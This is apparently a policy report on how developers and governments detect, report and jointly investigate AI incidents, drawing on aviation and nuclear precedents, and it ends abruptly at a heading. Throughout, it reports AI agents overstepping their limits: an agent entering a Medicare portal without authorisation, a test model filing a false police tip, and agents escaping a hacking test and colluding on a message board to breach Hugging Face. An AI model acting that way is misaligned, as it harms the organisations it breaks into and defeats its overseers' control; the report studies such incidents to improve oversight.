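The false police tip went undetected for even longer. On 18 July, an Anthropic model that was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police on 7 October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip marked as spam in the site's records and confirmed that it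 had never reached them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it. Anthropic told the police 81 days after the model submitted the tip, but had known about it for only the last week or two of that period.

In the visa case, late detection allowed the failure to happen again. Anthropic's testing produced one real application in May and 19 more in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If someone had noticed the May application, Anthropic could have fixed the test before August.

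| Case | Happened | Developer detected it | Developer told the affected body | Time undetected | Time known but undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | About ten weeks | One to two weeks |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | By 9 October | By 9 October | Unclear | Unclear |

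A developer can miss an incident even when it searches for one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did, and found three break-ins to real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff discovered that the search had missed a batch, and they found a fourth break-in from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access reduced them to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those without finding anything else as serious. Claude may have missed things when reviewing other Claude models' records, but no human team could have read that many.

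The January case also shows why developers need to keep their logs. Pustozerova and colleagues note that EU law requires logs from high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, and warn that this may be too short for a compromise that builds up slowly. Anthropic found the January break-in more than six months after it happened, so a developer that kept its test logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence before anyone looked.

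A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a deadline for searching logs. Developers could be required to check the logs of any test that could reach the internet, and to do so within 14 days. Under that rule, if the check worked, Anthropic would have found the police tip by 1 August and the May visa application well before the August ones.

### Telling the government

In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. According to Hoefer, it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their guidance on control incidents, which set up separate voluntary reporting channels.

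The task force demands that incidents be reported "immediately", but the demand is not a law, and developers can only report an incident once they have detected it. The demand also adds to the growing list of recipients a developer may have to consider, which includes California's emergency office, the EU's AI Office, three federal agencies, Michael's process and the organisation that the developer's agent broke into. A single form that reached all of them would be better than separate forms, especially outside working hours.

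Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each US agency involved in its October cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that the company withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is sensible in a public report, but it means a foreign official cannot tell whether their own government runs the same software. Governments therefore need a confidential way to tell each other more.

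The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to pass reports of serious incidents to the European Commission immediately. No comparable duty seems to exist between other governments. When OpenAI found the Medicare breach, Australia depended on the company to tell it.

### How aviation gets people to own up

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

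The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA had NASA, which had no power to punish them, collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received about two million reports. Its staff read each report, remove anything that identifies the people involved, and send out alerts about hazards.

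Pilots who report also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the pilot reported to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; and
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.

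NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

EU Regulation 376/2014 requires pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and others in aviation to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Their organisation then has another 72 hours to tell the national authority. The regulation also bars employers from punishing staff for what they report. Subject to national criminal law, states may not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know about only because of the report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. National authorities put the reports into a shared European database, which has no equivalent in AI governance.

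Proposals for an AI safe harbour are less developed. GovAI recommends a pilot, and American lawmakers could model a safe harbour on a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. That law stops regulators from basing enforcement on information they got only through a company's report under the law. It also keeps the report itself out of lawsuits. A court can still demand the company's logs, emails and other records, because the law protects only what the company wrote in order to report.

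The obvious objection is that immunity shields negligence. If reporting an incident blocked all punishment, a company could ignore months of warnings that its test environment was poorly isolated and, after its agent damaged a hospital's systems, avoid any penalty by filing a report the next morning.

Defenders reply that a well-drafted safe harbour excludes gross negligence, as the EU regulation does, and lets prosecutors use other evidence, as the American cyber law does. They also argue that the authorities give up little, because without the report they might never have known about the incident. The 2026 cases support the second argument. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them, and Services Australia started investigating only after it read OpenAI's email.

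Aviation's success is weaker evidence than it looks that a similar system would work for AI. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, but nobody knows how many pilots would report without the immunity. The program's move from the FAA to NASA suggests that who receives the reports matters at least as much as immunity. Removing names also protects reporters much better in an industry with hundreds of thousands of pilots than in one with a handful of frontier developers, where a few details about the model would identify the company.

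Pilots also risk dying in the next accident, whereas AI developers are companies whose lawyers could use reports strategically. The FAA's separate programme for companies is therefore the better model for developers. It waives the fine only if the company reports the violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it at once and makes a lasting fix. An AI version could add a time limit, protecting developers that report within a day or two of detecting an incident but not those that wait 29 days. NASA's approach would suit the engineers inside these companies, who could report a near miss to an outside body without asking their employer's permission.

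### What Chernobyl taught governments about warning each other

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 am on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 km away, and Swedish officials questioned Moscow. Soviet television broadcast a short announcement that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the accident, and it came into force a month later.

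A country's duty to notify others begins when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border in a way that could matter for another country's safety. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. The country must notify the states that are or may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the IAEA, and must also notify the IAEA itself. The weak point is that the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it could matter to anyone else.

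The notice covers:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the assumed or established cause, and how the situation may develop;
- what escaped, in what form and roughly how much;
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it;
- radiation measurements, and how the release is likely to behave over time; and
- the protective measures taken or planned outside the site.

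Under the convention, a government must report whatever information it has and then send updates. The word "assumed" is valuable because it lets officials send a warning before they know the cause. Each country must also name a contact point that is available at all hours. Such a contact point would have saved Australia a day and a half in September.

The convention covers every nuclear reactor, wherever it is, but not nuclear weapons. A separate article lets countries report other nuclear accidents if they choose, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states declared that they would do so for accidents with weapons. This compromise brought those five states into the treaty without legally obliging them to reveal military secrets. An AI agreement could copy it by making notification compulsory for civilian systems and voluntary for military ones. That would be better than the complete military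 exemptions in current AI rules, though governments would argue about whether a general-purpose model counts as civilian or military.

The convention has no penalty for countries that fail to report an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely the Mayak nuclear complex, but Russia denied that there had been an accident there. No country ever notified the others that it was the source.

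The stations detected the radiation because it drifts across borders and anyone with the right instrument can measure it. A government that hides a large radiation accident therefore runs a serious risk of being found out. AI incidents leave no comparable evidence for outsiders to detect. If the victims don't notice, as in Philadelphia, a duty to notify depends almost entirely on the honesty of the developer and its government.

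### The channel between the United States and China

A warning system that leaves out either the United States or China would miss many of the most capable models. The two governments discussed a formal AI dialogue in May 2026, when President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, but did not set one up. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that American negotiators kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing wants to reopen that issue. The first official Chinese account of the meeting mentioned AI but did not address the proposal.

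On 23 September, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei asked the UN Security Council to work towards a global alert system, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. The next day, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". China's commerce ministry confirmed the same day that China and the US had held their first AI dialogue.

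The two governments then published nearly identical commitments. On 25 September, the White House announced that they had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The next day, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) used the same phrase, but with "AI" instead of "SI". Each statement has one sentence on the channel. China promised the next round of the dialogue "in" November, and the White House promised it "by" November.

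On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a way to warn quickly of serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before release and keep them under human oversight. A week later, before the November talks, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

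The two governments have agreed that a channel should exist and that they will keep talking. It is unclear what would trigger its use. Bessent first spoke of threats to national security and later of serious incidents involving either side's models, while the joint wording covers any "incident". Neither September statement names an operator for the channel or sets a response time.

These details matter because earlier communication lines between the two countries have failed in crises. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) recounts that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon and immediately asked for a call between the defence ministers, but China declined. China was the injured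 party both times, as it would be if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital.

A written channel would avoid part of this problem, because a message can arrive without any minister taking a call. The United States and the Soviet Union built one in the late 1980s, when each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center with staff on duty around the clock. The centres mostly exchanged routine treaty notices, so the staff knew that the link worked and what a normal message looked like. The United States and China could do the same by sending a monthly test message and regularly exchanging reports of minor incidents.

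Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the American proposal doesn't depend on strategic trust, because it starts from vulnerabilities that both countries share. Sun wants named contacts, an agreed way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted whether the two sides would use the mechanism effectively. Lim and Kok point out that it gives companies no role. That may be the most serious problem, because if OpenAI takes 54 days to find a breach and another 29 to report it, even a fast hotline won't carry the warning until day 83.

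A case from spring 2026 shows the channel's uses and limits. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report had wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The error came from a chatbot that an analyst had used to combine public information with secret intelligence about the ship's manifest. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review caught the mistake. CNN broke the story, and its sources said the intelligence "almost started a war". *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, stays close to CNN's version, though the newspaper has an obvious interest in the story.

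The channel would not have prevented this near miss. Until the review, the Americans did not know they had an AI failure to report. Once they knew, they could call off the boarding themselves. Telling Beijing afterwards would have meant admitting that they held secret intelligence about the ship, so they would have been very unlikely to volunteer the information. And since no harm followed, a channel for "incidents" might not cover it.

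If the boarding had gone ahead, American officials could have used the channel to explain quickly that they had acted on a mistake, before Chinese commanders decided how to respond. That would work only if someone in Beijing read and believed the message, which is much more likely if the same office has been sending accurate messages for months.

### A sample first notice

A first notice should be short enough to write in an hour and useful even if half the entries are "not known". The sample below is written as if the US government had warned the Australian government about the Medicare breach. The facts of the breach come from Information Age, while the entries on contacts, similar systems, evidence, requests and publication are illustrative.

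| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| From and to | US AI incident desk, to Australia's National Cyber Security Coordinator. Both numbers staffed 24 hours a day |
| Status | First notice. Details may change |
| What happened | An AI agent in internal use at OpenAI entered a government data portal without authorisation |
| When it happened | 18 June 2026, between about 18:00 and 19:00 UTC |
| When the developer detected it | By 12 August 2026 |
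| What it affected | Medicare's statistics portal. The agent also tried, without success, to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare |
| Type of system | Internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model |
| Known effects | The agent retrieved public and non-public data. No evidence that it reached patient records |
| Is it continuing? | No evidence of continuing access |
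| Cause | Not established |
| Could it happen elsewhere? | Possibly, on similar portals. Technical details by secure call only |
| Evidence | OpenAI has preserved its logs |
| What we ask of you | Acknowledge this notice, preserve the portal's own logs and name a technical contact |
| Publication | None before a date that both governments and OpenAI agree |

The notice leaves out how the agent got in, because a shared inbox of unrepaired weaknesses would attract attackers. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that incident reports can leak and that attackers may target the reporting system itself. Their longer list of useful information, such as the agent's memory, tools and degree of autonomy, belongs in later updates. The notice gives a range of times because the clocks in different parts of an agent's system may not match. The publication entry addresses a problem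 from the Medicare case, where government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

The deadlines count from when the incident is detected. Those given in hours are a proposal, while the final 30-day limit follows the EU's aviation rules on preliminary analysis.

| Hours after detection | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer | An employee has good reason to believe that an incident has happened. The clock starts even if lawyers have not classified it |
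| 2 | Developer | Stops the agent and preserves the logs |
| 6 | Developer | Phones the affected organisation if the danger may be continuing |
| 24 | Developer | Sends a written report to its own government and the affected organisation |
| 30 | Developer's government | Sends the first notice to every country that may be affected |
| 32 | Receiving government | Acknowledges the notice. If it doesn't, the sender phones a second contact and the embassy |
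| 72 | Developer's government | Sends an update, even if there is nothing new |
| 720 (30 days) | Developer and its government | Share a preliminary account of the cause |

If the reporting period had started on 12 August, Australia's cyber coordinator would have known about the breach on 13 August, about five weeks earlier than they did. The six-hour deadline for a phone call is meant for ongoing incidents, when an affected organisation may need to disconnect a system before either government has finished its paperwork.

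## Setting up a joint inquiry: members, powers and protections

After the first warnings about an AI incident, the developer still holds most of the evidence and has the most to lose from an unflattering account. A joint inquiry lets other governments examine that evidence themselves. Governments need to agree beforehand on who leads, who may join, what members may see and what they must keep confidential, because these questions are much harder to settle once a particular company and country are in trouble. Aviation has had written rules on these questions since 1951, when ICAO adopted the first version of Annex 13.

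### How Annex 13 divides the work

Under ICAO's *Annex 13*, the country where an aircraft crashes must open and run an investigation. It may hand over all or part of the work to another country if both agree. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Ukraine handed the investigation to the Netherlands, home to most of the victims.

If the country where an aircraft crashed doesn't investigate, other countries may ask to do so in its place. The country where the aircraft is registered has first claim, followed by the airline's home country, the country of design and the country of final assembly. A country that gets no reply within 30 days should investigate with whatever information it has. It doesn't necessarily gain the right to enter the crash site or examine the wreckage, so the government there can still keep its investigators out.

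Each of those four countries may also send an accredited representative, normally an investigator from its own accident board, along with advisers. Any country that supplies information, facilities or experts at the lead country's request may do the same. Accredited representatives can visit the site, examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses and help read the flight recorders. They see all the relevant evidence and join the discussions about causes and recommendations, although the lead country may limit the participation of a country that is there only because it supplied help. They must share what they know and may not disclose findings without the lead country's consent, but they can report to their own governments so that those governments can act on a danger.

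Manufacturers and airlines don't get seats of their own. Their engineers attend as advisers and work under an accredited representative's supervision.

Each country whose citizens died may send an expert, who can visit the site, follow the investigation's progress and see whatever facts the lead country has approved for public release, but has no right to see the evidence itself.

ICAO describes preventing accidents as the "sole purpose" of such an investigation. The investigators must therefore work independently and separately from any proceedings about blame or liability. The lead country may not release certain records for other purposes. These include cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, medical information and the investigators' opinions and drafts. However, an authority that the country designates can allow disclosure if the benefit outweighs the likely damage to this investigation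 and future ones. Investigators must also refer requests for records to the original source where they can, so a court can still get an airline's maintenance logs from the airline.

For all but small aircraft, the lead country must send a preliminary report to the other countries involved and to ICAO within 30 days of an accident. ICAO also recommends publishing one within 30 days if the accident has attracted a lot of public attention. The lead country later circulates a draft of the final report and allows 30 days for comments, or 60 if a country asks for more time. It must then either change the draft to reflect the comments or, if the country that made them wishes, append them to the report. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If it can't, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

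Almost everything in this system depends on the lead country, which is its weakness. In March 2026, ICAO amended Annex 13 because some investigations had ended early or moved entirely to other organisations, and their reports came late or never. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation, or invite ICAO or other countries to observe. These measures are optional, and the amendment won't apply until November 2028.

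### Who grounded the 737 MAX, and when

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another 737 MAX 8, flown by Lion Air, had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that a single faulty sensor on the Ethiopian flight misread the angle at which air was meeting the wing. This triggered MCAS, an automated system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

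Most regulators grounded the aircraft before anyone had established this.

| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped flying the aircraft or banned it |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines, for its own fleet |
| 11 | China, the first regulator to act, then Indonesia |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Union |
| 13 | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, then Canada, then the United States |
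| 14 | Ethiopia's own regulator, for all of its airspace |

American officials at first saw "no basis" for a grounding, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). Park and Whitley reported in *Boeing Crisis Escalates as 737 MAX Is Barred From Australia and Singapore* (2019) that airlines and regulators from South America to Asia took a more cautious course a day after US regulators had stood by the jet. Britain and Australia broke with convention by going against the FAA, which had for decades defined what counted as airworthy (Fortune, 2019). China's decision carried weight partly because the country had 93 of the aircraft, about a quarter of the world's fleet, by PaxEx.Aero's (2019) count.

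The FAA changed its mind after seeing new evidence of similarities between the two crashes. All 387 aircraft were grounded by 18 March, which disrupted 8,600 flights a week, according to Aviation24.be's *The Boeing 737 MAX aircraft has been grounded since*.

The inquiry had hardly started by then, so it had little influence on the groundings. Regulators could ground the aircraft because each had the legal power to ban it from its own airspace without the consent of the manufacturer's government. An AI agreement should leave governments the same freedom. If a country had to wait for a joint finding before suspending a model, the developer's government could keep the model running by slowing the inquiry.

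### What the other countries got from taking part

Ethiopia led the inquiry. The United States joined as the country that had designed and built the aircraft, through its National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). France's accident investigators, the BEA, had no automatic right to join because the aircraft was neither designed in France nor flown by a French airline (BEA, *Annual Report 2019*). But the flight recorders were damaged, and Ethiopia asked the BEA to read them. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) says Ethiopia chose Paris to keep the recorders independent of the American manufacturer. Reading the recorders entitled France to a full accredited representative.

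The early work went quickly. BEA's *Safety Investigation into Boeing 737 MAX 8 Accident* (2019) announced on 18 March that Ethiopia had the recorder data, and Ethiopia published its preliminary report on 4 April, five days before the 30-day mark. The final report appeared on 23 December 2022, more than 45 months after the crash, a period that included a pandemic and a civil war. The FAA had cleared the aircraft to fly again just over two years earlier. Even in easier conditions, 12 months is optimistic for a major accident, and EASA's *Understanding aircraft accident investigations* acknowledges that such inquiries usually take longer.

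Interim recommendations made up for some of the delay. Ethiopia issued seven of its 15 recommendations within a year of the crash. The NTSB sent the FAA another seven in September 2019, while Ethiopia was still investigating.

The three countries agreed about MCAS but not about the pilots. Ethiopia named MCAS and its false sensor input as the only probable cause, and all ten contributing factors it listed concerned the system or Boeing's handling of it. The NTSB thought that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures, and wanted the report to list the crew's handling of the aircraft as a further cause. BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* likewise criticises the crew's actions, particularly before MCAS first activated, and faults the Ethiopian report for not analysing how the crew's training and the airline's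 organisation had contributed. France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so the BEA's criticism is hard to dismiss as an attempt to protect Boeing.

The NTSB and the BEA commented on drafts from January 2021, weren't satisfied with the changes and asked Ethiopia to append their comments. The published report instead linked to an outdated version of the NTSB's comments, according to NTSB (2022), and to a French document other than the one the BEA had finally requested. The report also differed significantly from the last draft the NTSB had seen. The NTSB published its comments four days after the report came out, and the BEA followed on 3 January. In a second round of objections, the NTSB complained that Ethiopia had left out evidence that a bird had probably broken the sensor.

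Taking part gave the Americans and the French the recorder data, a role in the technical tests and enough knowledge to disagree publicly in detail. They did not control the conclusions or the timetable. They also had no guarantee that readers of the report would see their objections, and Annex 13 has no penalty for a lead country that leaves comments out. Their dissent still became public, so anyone can compare the three accounts. The public was much worse off after the AI breakouts of 2026, when outsiders mostly had the developers' versions and METR's review of the Hugging Face breach.

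The inquiry was also badly placed to examine how the FAA had come to approve MCAS. The FAA set up a separate team to do this, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. According to the FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022), a former NTSB chairman led the team, and its members included experts from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including China's and Indonesia's but not Ethiopia's. The team delivered its recommendations in October 2019, seven months after the crash, and the FAA addressed all those about the 737 MAX before letting it fly again.

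### Dividing the roles in an AI incident

The evidence from an AI incident and the legal authority to investigate it may be spread across four countries, whereas after an air crash both are usually in the same place.

| Country | Closest role in aviation | Evidence it can reach | Its likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the developer sits | Design and manufacture | Training and test records, the model itself, the engineers | Protecting an important company |
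| Where the computers are | None | Server and network logs | Protecting its data-centre business |
| Where the organisation using the system sits | Operator | Instructions, permissions, contracts, staff | Blaming the model |
| Where the harm fell | Occurrence | Damaged systems, victims' records | Blaming foreigners |

The location of the computers is a poor basis for choosing the lead country. A cloud company can move a job between data centres for a reason as minor as the price of electricity, and the government hosting the servers may have no other interest in the case. The host government should have to preserve the logs, and it should have a seat on the inquiry because it can explain them.

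The country where the harm occurred is a better choice to lead the inquiry than the developer's country, because it has the strongest reason to find out what happened. Ethiopia led the investigation of the 2019 Boeing 737 MAX crash on the same basis, as the country where the plane went down. The developer's country has the best evidence and the most expertise, but if it always led, the United States and China would run nearly every inquiry into a frontier model, usually investigating their own companies. If several countries were harmed, they could choose one of themselves to lead within three days, and the worst-affected country would lead if they couldn't agree.

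This choice makes access to evidence more important than it is in aviation. Ethiopian investigators could drive to the crash site, whereas Australian investigators looking into the Medicare breach would need records from a company in California. An AI agreement would have to require the developer's government to obtain such records and share them, using its own legal powers if the company refused. If the lead country lacked the specialists to interpret the records, it could ask a third country to interpret them, as Ethiopia asked France.

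The rule works less well when the harm occurs in the developer's own country. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the United States would have led an inquiry into that breach. Other countries might have had no seat on it, even though their companies relied on the same developer's models. A modest remedy would be to let the other participating countries jointly choose an observer.

### A hypothetical incident in four countries

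Suppose a medical-supplies company in Singapore uses an AI agent to track its customers' stock. An American company developed the agent's model, which runs in a Norwegian data centre. One night, without being told to, the agent enters a Kenyan hospital group's pharmacy system and alters some records. The hospitals postpone 60 operations while they check their medicines, and wrong doses injure two patients.

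Kenya would lead because the harm occurred there. It would hold the altered records and interview the hospital staff. Singapore would obtain the company's instructions to the agent and the list of systems the agent had permission to use. Norway would preserve the server logs. The United States would obtain the developer's safety tests and any earlier reports of similar behaviour, and the developer's engineers would advise the American representative. If Kenya asked France to reconstruct the agent's actions from the logs, France would join the inquiry as a member for that part of the work.

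A dispute like the one over Flight 302 would be likely. The American representative might argue that the Singaporean company gave the agent far too much freedom, while Kenya might blame the model for using it. Both could be right, and a good report would explain how the two failures combined.

The countries could adopt terms of reference along these lines:

1. **Purpose.** The inquiry will establish why the agent entered and altered the hospital group's records, and how to prevent similar incidents. It will not assign blame or liability.
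2. **Lead.** Kenya appoints the investigator in charge, who decides how to conduct the inquiry.
3. **Members.** Norway, Singapore and the United States each appoint one accredited representative and up to four advisers. Company staff may serve only as advisers.
4. **Scope.** The inquiry covers the period from the model's last safety test before release to the hospitals' recovery. It includes management decisions about permissions, monitoring and staffing.
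5. **Evidence.** Each member preserves relevant records within 24 hours and provides access within seven days. A member that refuses must explain why in writing, and the final report will list every refusal.
6. **Confidentiality.** Members use witness statements, patient data, trade secrets and drafts only for the inquiry. Courts may still seek original records from their owners.
7. **Urgent action.** Any member may warn its own regulators at any time. Nothing here stops a country from suspending the system.
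8. **Reports.** Kenya publishes a preliminary report by day 30, circulates a draft by day 120 and publishes the final report by day 180. Members have 30 days to comment on the draft.
9. **Disagreement.** Kenya prints each member's final comments in the same document as the report. If it doesn't, the member may publish them at once.

The six-month limit is half of aviation's target because the developer may well have replaced the model within a year. Six months could be too short for a complicated case. An inquiry that runs late would still have published its preliminary findings, and readers would know from the rule on refusals which government had delayed it.

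### Who could host an inquiry

The NTSB is the obvious model for a national board. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, so it can criticise the FAA without answering to the department that runs it. It has permanent staff and can issue subpoenas, and American law bars the use of its accident reports in lawsuits for damages.

The United States has no equivalent for AI. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, September 2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency after the AI breakouts. It quotes the argument that the harm so far has been limited, but "luck is no substitute for the law". In November, a bipartisan bill proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026).

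Congress can learn from the recent failure of the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered the board's creation in 2021, inspired by the NTSB, and the Department of Homeland Security launched it in 2022. Its members were federal officials and private-sector experts who served part-time. It completed three reviews. One covered a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and another covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who were often teenagers. The third, published in 2024, examined how hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including those of senior American officials. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

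That last report shows that a review board can be blunt about a powerful company. But the board had no subpoena power and relied on Microsoft's cooperation. Some of its members worked for technology companies, including Microsoft's competitors. It also never produced the review of the SolarWinds hack that Biden's order had told it to do first. In January 2025, the department dismissed all its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies.

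An AI board would need to be set up by statute, so that a department can't dismiss all its members overnight. It would also need subpoena power, full-time investigators and the right to choose its own cases. If it couldn't choose its cases, officials could steer it away from incidents that embarrass the government.

An ad hoc team of two governments would be quicker to set up, since it needs no new law or treaty. For example, the United States and China could each appoint five investigators after an incident that affected both. The Joint Authorities Technical Review is an encouraging precedent because it included Chinese experts and finished within months. However, the FAA convened it voluntarily, under heavy pressure and after every other major regulator had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. A government under less pressure could decline. An ad hoc team also has only the legal powers that its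 members bring.

The network of AI safety institutes has the right technical skills for a joint inquiry, but it would be better as a source of advisers than as the host. Governments launched it in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and Kenya, but without China. The institutes mostly test models by agreement with developers and can't compel anyone to hand over evidence. They would also have a conflict of interest whenever an incident involved a model they had tested before release, because investigators would have to examine what those tests had missed.

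A new international body could look more neutral than any of these, and smaller countries could use its experts. But governments would have to negotiate a treaty, then decide whether the body's investigators could enter a private laboratory without permission. Aviation has managed for decades without a central investigator. ICAO writes the procedures, and national boards conduct nearly all investigations.

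The most practical arrangement is probably for national boards to form a joint team after each incident, under terms agreed in advance. Its weakness is that the countries that host frontier developers would each need a board. In the Kenyan example, no US agency today would have the job that the NTSB had in the Ethiopian inquiry.

### Secrets, lawsuits and military systems

Most AI inquiries would need the agent's logs, its permissions, the test results and the relevant internal messages. They would seldom need the model's weights or the full details of how it was trained. Developers will still object that an inquiry would expose their trade secrets, but Boeing had secrets too, and its engineers had to explain MCAS to foreign investigators. To protect the most sensitive material, investigators could read it on the developer's premises and take away only notes that both sides had checked. This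 would slow the investigators down. A company could also abuse the checking by marking everything as secret, so the investigator in charge should have the final say on what the notes may contain.

Some findings could also help people cause harm. A report that explained how an agent had got past its safeguards might serve as instructions for the next attacker. The inquiry could publish the general cause and the recommended fix, and give the technical details only to governments and developers that need them to protect their systems. Independent researchers then couldn't check the reasoning, but an expert from a country with no stake in the incident could read both versions and say publicly whether the published one is a fair summary.

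Espionage is a more serious problem. A Chinese investigator inside an American laboratory, or an American inside a Chinese one, would learn things of military and commercial value even without trying. The design of an airliner's control system is much less sensitive, so the presence of Chinese experts on the 737 MAX review doesn't settle whether rivals could investigate AI incidents together. Annex 13 partly addresses the problem by letting the lead country restrict some participants to the subject that entitled them to take part. Rival governments could exchange written questions and answers, and let a third country that both trusted read the logs. Rivals should probably get no access to model weights or training methods, because the risk of espionage is too great. An inquiry can still establish a good deal without them, although it may not be able to explain why a model behaved as it did.

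Lawyers for a developer will worry that whatever its engineers tell investigators will end up in court. Protecting witness statements would address most of this concern, provided that the company's original records remain available to prosecutors and plaintiffs. Companies can still face prosecution during a no-blame inquiry. Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a US criminal charge over the 737 MAX, almost two years before Ethiopia's investigators published their final report. The two processes ran separately, in line with Annex 13. The protection is harder to guarantee across borders, because a promise by Kenya doesn't bind a court in California. Each participating country would need to write the same protection into its own law before an incident happens.

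Governments will insist on excluding military systems, and an agreement that tried to include them would probably attract few signatures. The exclusion should cover only how armed forces use a model. Otherwise a developer could put its whole product beyond investigation by selling one copy to a defence ministry. Investigators can sometimes establish a military cause from civilian evidence alone. The Dutch inquiry into Flight 17 identified the type of missile that hit the aircraft, although nobody had admitted firing it. The final report should record when a government withholds evidence on military grounds, so that readers at least know where the explanation is incomplete.

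## Finding the cause: evidence and analysis

A joint inquiry can explain an AI incident only if the evidence still exists and the investigators can interpret it. The breach of Hugging Face is the best case to learn from so far, because two sets of investigators have published long accounts of it.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test of their hacking ability onto the internet took credentials, private data and source code from Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had been communicating on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

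### What investigators need

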